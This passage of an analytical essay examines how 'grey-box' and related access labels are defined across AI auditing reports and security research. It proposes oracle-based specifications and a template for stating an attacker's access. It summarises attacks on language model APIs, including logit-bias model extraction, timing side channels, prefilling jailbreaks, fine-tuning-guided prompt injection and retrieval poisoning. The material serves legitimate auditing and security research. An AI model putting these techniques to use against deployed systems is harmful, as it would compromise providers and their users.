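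*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an independent auditor's partial visibility into a company's models, "such as chain-of-thought, sampling probabilities, or some activation patterns". Chain-of-thought is the text a model writes while it reasons, and activations are the network's internal numerical values. However, the lowest of the report's four audit levels already includes chain-of-thought and logits, while grey-box access is introduced only at the second level.

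*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, presents a different scheme. The two reports share two authors.

| Access | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| A version without training to refuse harmful requests | Outside-the-box | Black-box |
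| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Outside-the-box | White-box |

"Outside-the-box" is a separate category that also includes source code, training data and internal documents. If a company promises an auditor black-box access, the auditor may expect to read the model's reasoning under one scheme but not the other.

Other uses of "grey-box" have even less in common. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, calls an evaluation grey-box if the evaluator knows the organization that uses the model, including its rules and users, even though the model stays closed. In *AESOP* (2026), which describes an attack that overloads systems built from several models, the grey-box attacker knows public facts about the models' designs and calculates gradients on similar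 models. *Diff Mining* (2026) presents a method for finding what fine-tuning changed in a model. The paper classifies the method as grey-box because the method needs token scores, but adds that it can work in "near blackbox" settings where an API returns the top log-probabilities.

A label such as "grey-box" can be precise if a paper defines it as an oracle. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) does this for an auditor who checks a company's claim about a model, for example that it answers 90% of questions correctly. With black-box sampling, each call returns a random test question. With grey-box sampling, the caller chooses the random seed, so the auditor and the company can each generate the same question.

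Let g be the gap between the largest error the auditor should tolerate in the claim and the smallest error it must catch. Couteau and colleagues proved that a black-box auditor generally needs about 1/g² samples, however many messages it exchanges with the company. With grey-box sampling, about 1/g are enough. If g is one percentage point, the auditor needs roughly 10,000 black-box samples or 100 grey-box samples, ignoring constant factors. In the grey-box case, the company still has to evaluate about 10,000 questions, but the auditor can regenerate a few of them from their seeds to check the company's work. However, only computer-generated questions have seeds, and these questions may not resemble what real users ask.

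### Knowledge and capabilities

Definitions of white-box, grey-box and black-box differ partly because some describe what an attacker knows and others describe what it can do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge and access together, and defines grey-box only as falling between white-box and black-box.

In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates what attackers can do from what they know. It lists capabilities, such as control over training data or the ability to query a model, and uses white-box, grey-box and black-box to describe how much the attacker knows. Someone who poisons a few web pages can therefore have black-box knowledge and still control part of the training data. However, the taxonomy still treats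 query access as a single capability, whether the API returns a word or twenty log-probabilities.

A game also separates the adversary's knowledge, which it receives as an input at the start, from its capabilities, which it receives as oracles. Huang and colleagues' two attackers have the same oracle but different inputs.

Attackers can also use their capabilities to gain knowledge. Zhou and colleagues describe LLMmap, a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses. It needs eight interactions with the application and is over 95% accurate. *AESOP* notes that a model's design often leaks through its response times. A threat model that assumes the attacker doesn't know the architecture may therefore stop being accurate after the first few queries.

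### What each interface feature changed

The cases so far allow a more direct comparison of the labels with the oracles.

| Feature | Usual label | Oracle | Effect in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Black-box | Takes a prompt and returns generated text | Enough to train an imitation |
| Top-k log-probabilities | Black-box or grey-box | Takes a prompt and returns the k highest log-probabilities | With biases applied, cut the cost of measuring a logit from 3.7 queries to 0.25 |
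| Logit bias | None | Also takes a list of numbers to add to the logits | Brought hidden tokens into the top five |
| Response time | None | Returns a time with each answer, which can depend on other customers' prompts | Revealed caches shared by all customers at seven providers |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box or outside-the-box | Takes data and settings, and returns losses and a copy to query | Guided prompt injections that worked 65% to 82% of the time |
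| Query limit | None | Stops answering after N calls | Mattered most for label-only attacks, which needed about 2,500 queries per record to match attacks with scores |

Three of the six features have no usual label, so a provider could add or remove any of them without changing how researchers describe its API. The table also leaves out features that may matter just as much. One is prefilling, which lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Zhou and colleagues report that some jailbreaks that combine prompt templates and random search with features such as prefilling work almost every time on many models. Prefilling reveals nothing about the model's internals, so it doesn't bring the attacker any closer to white-box access.

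Suya and colleagues' classification of image attacks was a step towards oracle specifications, because it recorded the feedback an attacker receives separately from the data the attacker has.

### Why access doesn't fit on one scale

Zhou and colleagues sorted the attackers in their survey of 120 studies into six classes. The last column here counts the survey's 25 classes of attack by attacker:

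| Attacker | Access | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends prompts and sees text, sometimes with log-probabilities or embeddings | 14 |
| Customization user | Uploads fine-tuning data | 1 |
| Content injector | Controls web pages, emails or tool outputs that the model reads | 3 |
| Side-channel observer | Times a shared server or watches encrypted traffic | 2 |
| Provider or intermediary | Sees prompts, outputs and server settings | 3 |
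| Supply-chain attacker | Controls training data, model files or the software that loads them | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues say they didn't order the classes by strength. A side-channel observer sees no content but can learn about other customers. The provider sees everything on its own servers but not what is on the customer's computer. One person can also belong to several classes, as when a developer fine-tunes a model and controls the documents it retrieves.

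Eleven of the 25 attacks require only text, and two require log-probabilities. None requires the parameters of the model under attack, partly because the survey leaves out attacks that modify the weights of open models. A scale from black to white would put most of these attacks at the black end and have no obvious place for the rest. In one attack on a system that retrieves documents, planting five texts per question among millions of others produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The survey lists the required access as control of content, which can't be ranked as more or less access than seeing log-probabilities.

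One way to compare two kinds of access is by whether an attacker with one could work out every answer the other would provide. Access to a probability for every class is at least as strong as access to the top label, because the attacker can work out the label from the probabilities. Log-probabilities and the server's response time can't be ranked this way, because neither can be worked out from the other. The comparison therefore gives a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked, whereas a scale has to rank every pair.

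Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked by strength. Suppose an API has five permissions that a provider can grant or refuse an attacker, and none can substitute for another. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of permissions, which form 496 pairs. In 211 of these pairs, one set contains everything in the other. In the remaining 285, each set contains something the other lacks, so neither attacker is stronger overall. Real permissions sometimes substitute for each other, which lets researchers rank more of the pairs.

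The query budget also affects whether one permission can substitute for another. With unlimited queries, an attacker who can bias tokens but sees only text can learn almost as much about the logits as one who also sees the top five scores with the biases applied. With 1,000 queries and the best known attacks, the attacker who sees only text measures about 270 logits, while the one who also sees scores measures 4,000.

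Both auditing reports partly allow for this. Brundage and colleagues say that black-box, grey-box and white-box access are cumulative but outside-the-box access is separate. Charnock and colleagues give separate ratings for access to the model, information about it and the time available. Time can matter a lot. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

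### What labels are good for

People who don't write pseudocode also make decisions about access. The EU code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make this more precise, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. A regulator could then require "at least level 2", which a company director or a member of parliament would understand.

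Levels also make planning easier, because nobody could estimate the cost of an audit for every possible set of permissions. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the next.

Researchers also need categories to compare studies. Zhou and colleagues could count attacks across 120 papers only because they had first sorted the papers into categories. As a check, a second author independently classified 30 of the papers. Agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 depending on the property, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can evidently apply broad categories consistently if the categories are defined in writing.

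Charnock and colleagues' levels are useful because each comes with a list of specific permissions, which is already close to a list of oracles. Without that list, an auditor and a company could sign a contract for "grey-box access" and then disagree about whether it includes fine-tuning.

Access levels also bundle permissions that a company might want to grant separately. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning and log-probabilities in the same grey-box group, and warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, but an auditor who only wants to fine-tune the model doesn't need log-probabilities. Labels are good enough for a summary or a broad rule, but an audit contract or a security claim should list the permissions.

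### Objections to security games

Listing an attacker's permissions doesn't require a full security game, and some researchers doubt that games describe real attacks well. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a version of this complaint in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Attackers often prefer simple tricks and knowledge of their target to the elaborate optimization in research papers.

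A game's oracle rules allow simple tricks because they restrict the adversary's access, not its method. An adversary can win the evasion game by guessing or by calculating gradients. The game's other rules are a bigger problem, because they can exclude simple attacks that people really use. If a game allows only tiny changes to each pixel, it excludes someone who crops a banned picture or covers part of it with text. A proof that nobody can win this game would not show that a website is safe from users who do this. The rules have to be based on a study of real attacks, which the formal method does not provide.

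Cryptographers might object that most machine learning games have no hardness assumption behind them. ElGamal's security proof assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, but no comparable problem supports the claim that an attacker can't infer membership in a language model's training data. Salem and colleagues found that researchers rarely used privacy games in proofs, even though games are especially convenient for that purpose.

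Some valuable proofs, such as those for differential privacy, hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Couteau and colleagues' lower bound is on the number of samples, so a faster computer doesn't help the auditor get around it. But for most attacks on language model APIs, nobody has a proof of any kind. A game still specifies the experiment clearly, though a low score for the attacker may only mean that the known attacks are weak.

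Real services also do many things at once, whereas a typical game proceeds one step at a time. Salem and colleagues' query-limited oracle, for example, uses a single counter. Suppose a service runs on two servers that each keep their own copy of the counter and compare totals once a minute. An attacker with a limit of 100 queries could send 100 to each server before the next comparison and receive 200 answers, which is impossible in the game.

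In Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 cryptographic model of how two parties agree on a key, the adversary can run many sessions at once and decide when each message arrives. A machine learning game could also let the adversary choose the order of events, but this makes proofs and experiments harder.

Combining different attackers is harder still. Zhou and colleagues describe an application that faces four attacks at once: a web page contains hidden instructions for the model, the agent sends private data to the attacker, another customer recovers the system prompt from response times, and a reseller substitutes a cheaper model. They conclude that testing a defence against only one of these attacks gives little assurance about the whole system. The usual games have the same limitation because each covers only one of the attacks.

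A precisely specified game can still describe the wrong system. It may leave out leaks such as response time. The oracle in these games also answers with the model the challenger trained, whereas a deployed service may use a different one. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs had a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. Brundage and colleagues add that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluators. Even a precise measurement of an adversary's advantage against the released Llama model may therefore be wrong for an endpoint with the same name.

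People can test an assumption once it is written down. Gao and colleagues compared samples from an API with samples from the released weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would typically detect a changed model about three times in four. Customers can run this test only if they have the original weights. Customers of a closed model can check whether its behaviour has changed since an earlier test, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

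### A template for stating access

A useful statement of access can fit in a short table. This one describes a customer of OpenAI's chat completions API who wants to find the width of a model's hidden state.

| What to state | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Chat completions API, December 2026, with a named model |
| Knowledge at the start | Public documentation, but not the parameters, hidden width or training data |
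| Inputs | Prompts, and logit biases from −100 to 100 |
| Answers | Text, and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position |
| Combinations | Biases affect the text but, since OpenAI's change after the 2024 attack, not the log-probabilities |
| Other signals | Response time, and the number of input tokens that came from the cache |
| Shared with others | Servers, but caches only within an organization |
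| Changes to the model | None through this interface |
| Limits | Rate limits that depend on the account, and a price per token |
| Goal and baseline | Name the exact width; compare with the success rate of guessing common widths |

The entries describe the most access that the interface offers. OpenAI's newer reasoning models accept fewer settings, so a researcher attacking one would have to test each permission and delete those the model rejects. An entry can also be "unknown", which is more informative than leaving it out. For example, the researcher may not know how the service rounds log-probabilities, and the rounding affects how accurately an attacker can measure the hidden width.

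The template can also easily describe a different attacker of the same model. A user of an application built on this API might see only text and response times, so the researcher would remove the biases and log-probabilities from the table. If the application put a system prompt before the user's message, the researcher would add that prompt to the inputs the attacker can't see.

Where space is short, one phrase can replace the table: "black-box access to text and up to 20 log-probabilities, with logit bias applied only to the text". This is longer than "black-box access", but from it readers in 2024 would have learned that OpenAI had blocked the cheapest way to recover its models' last layer.
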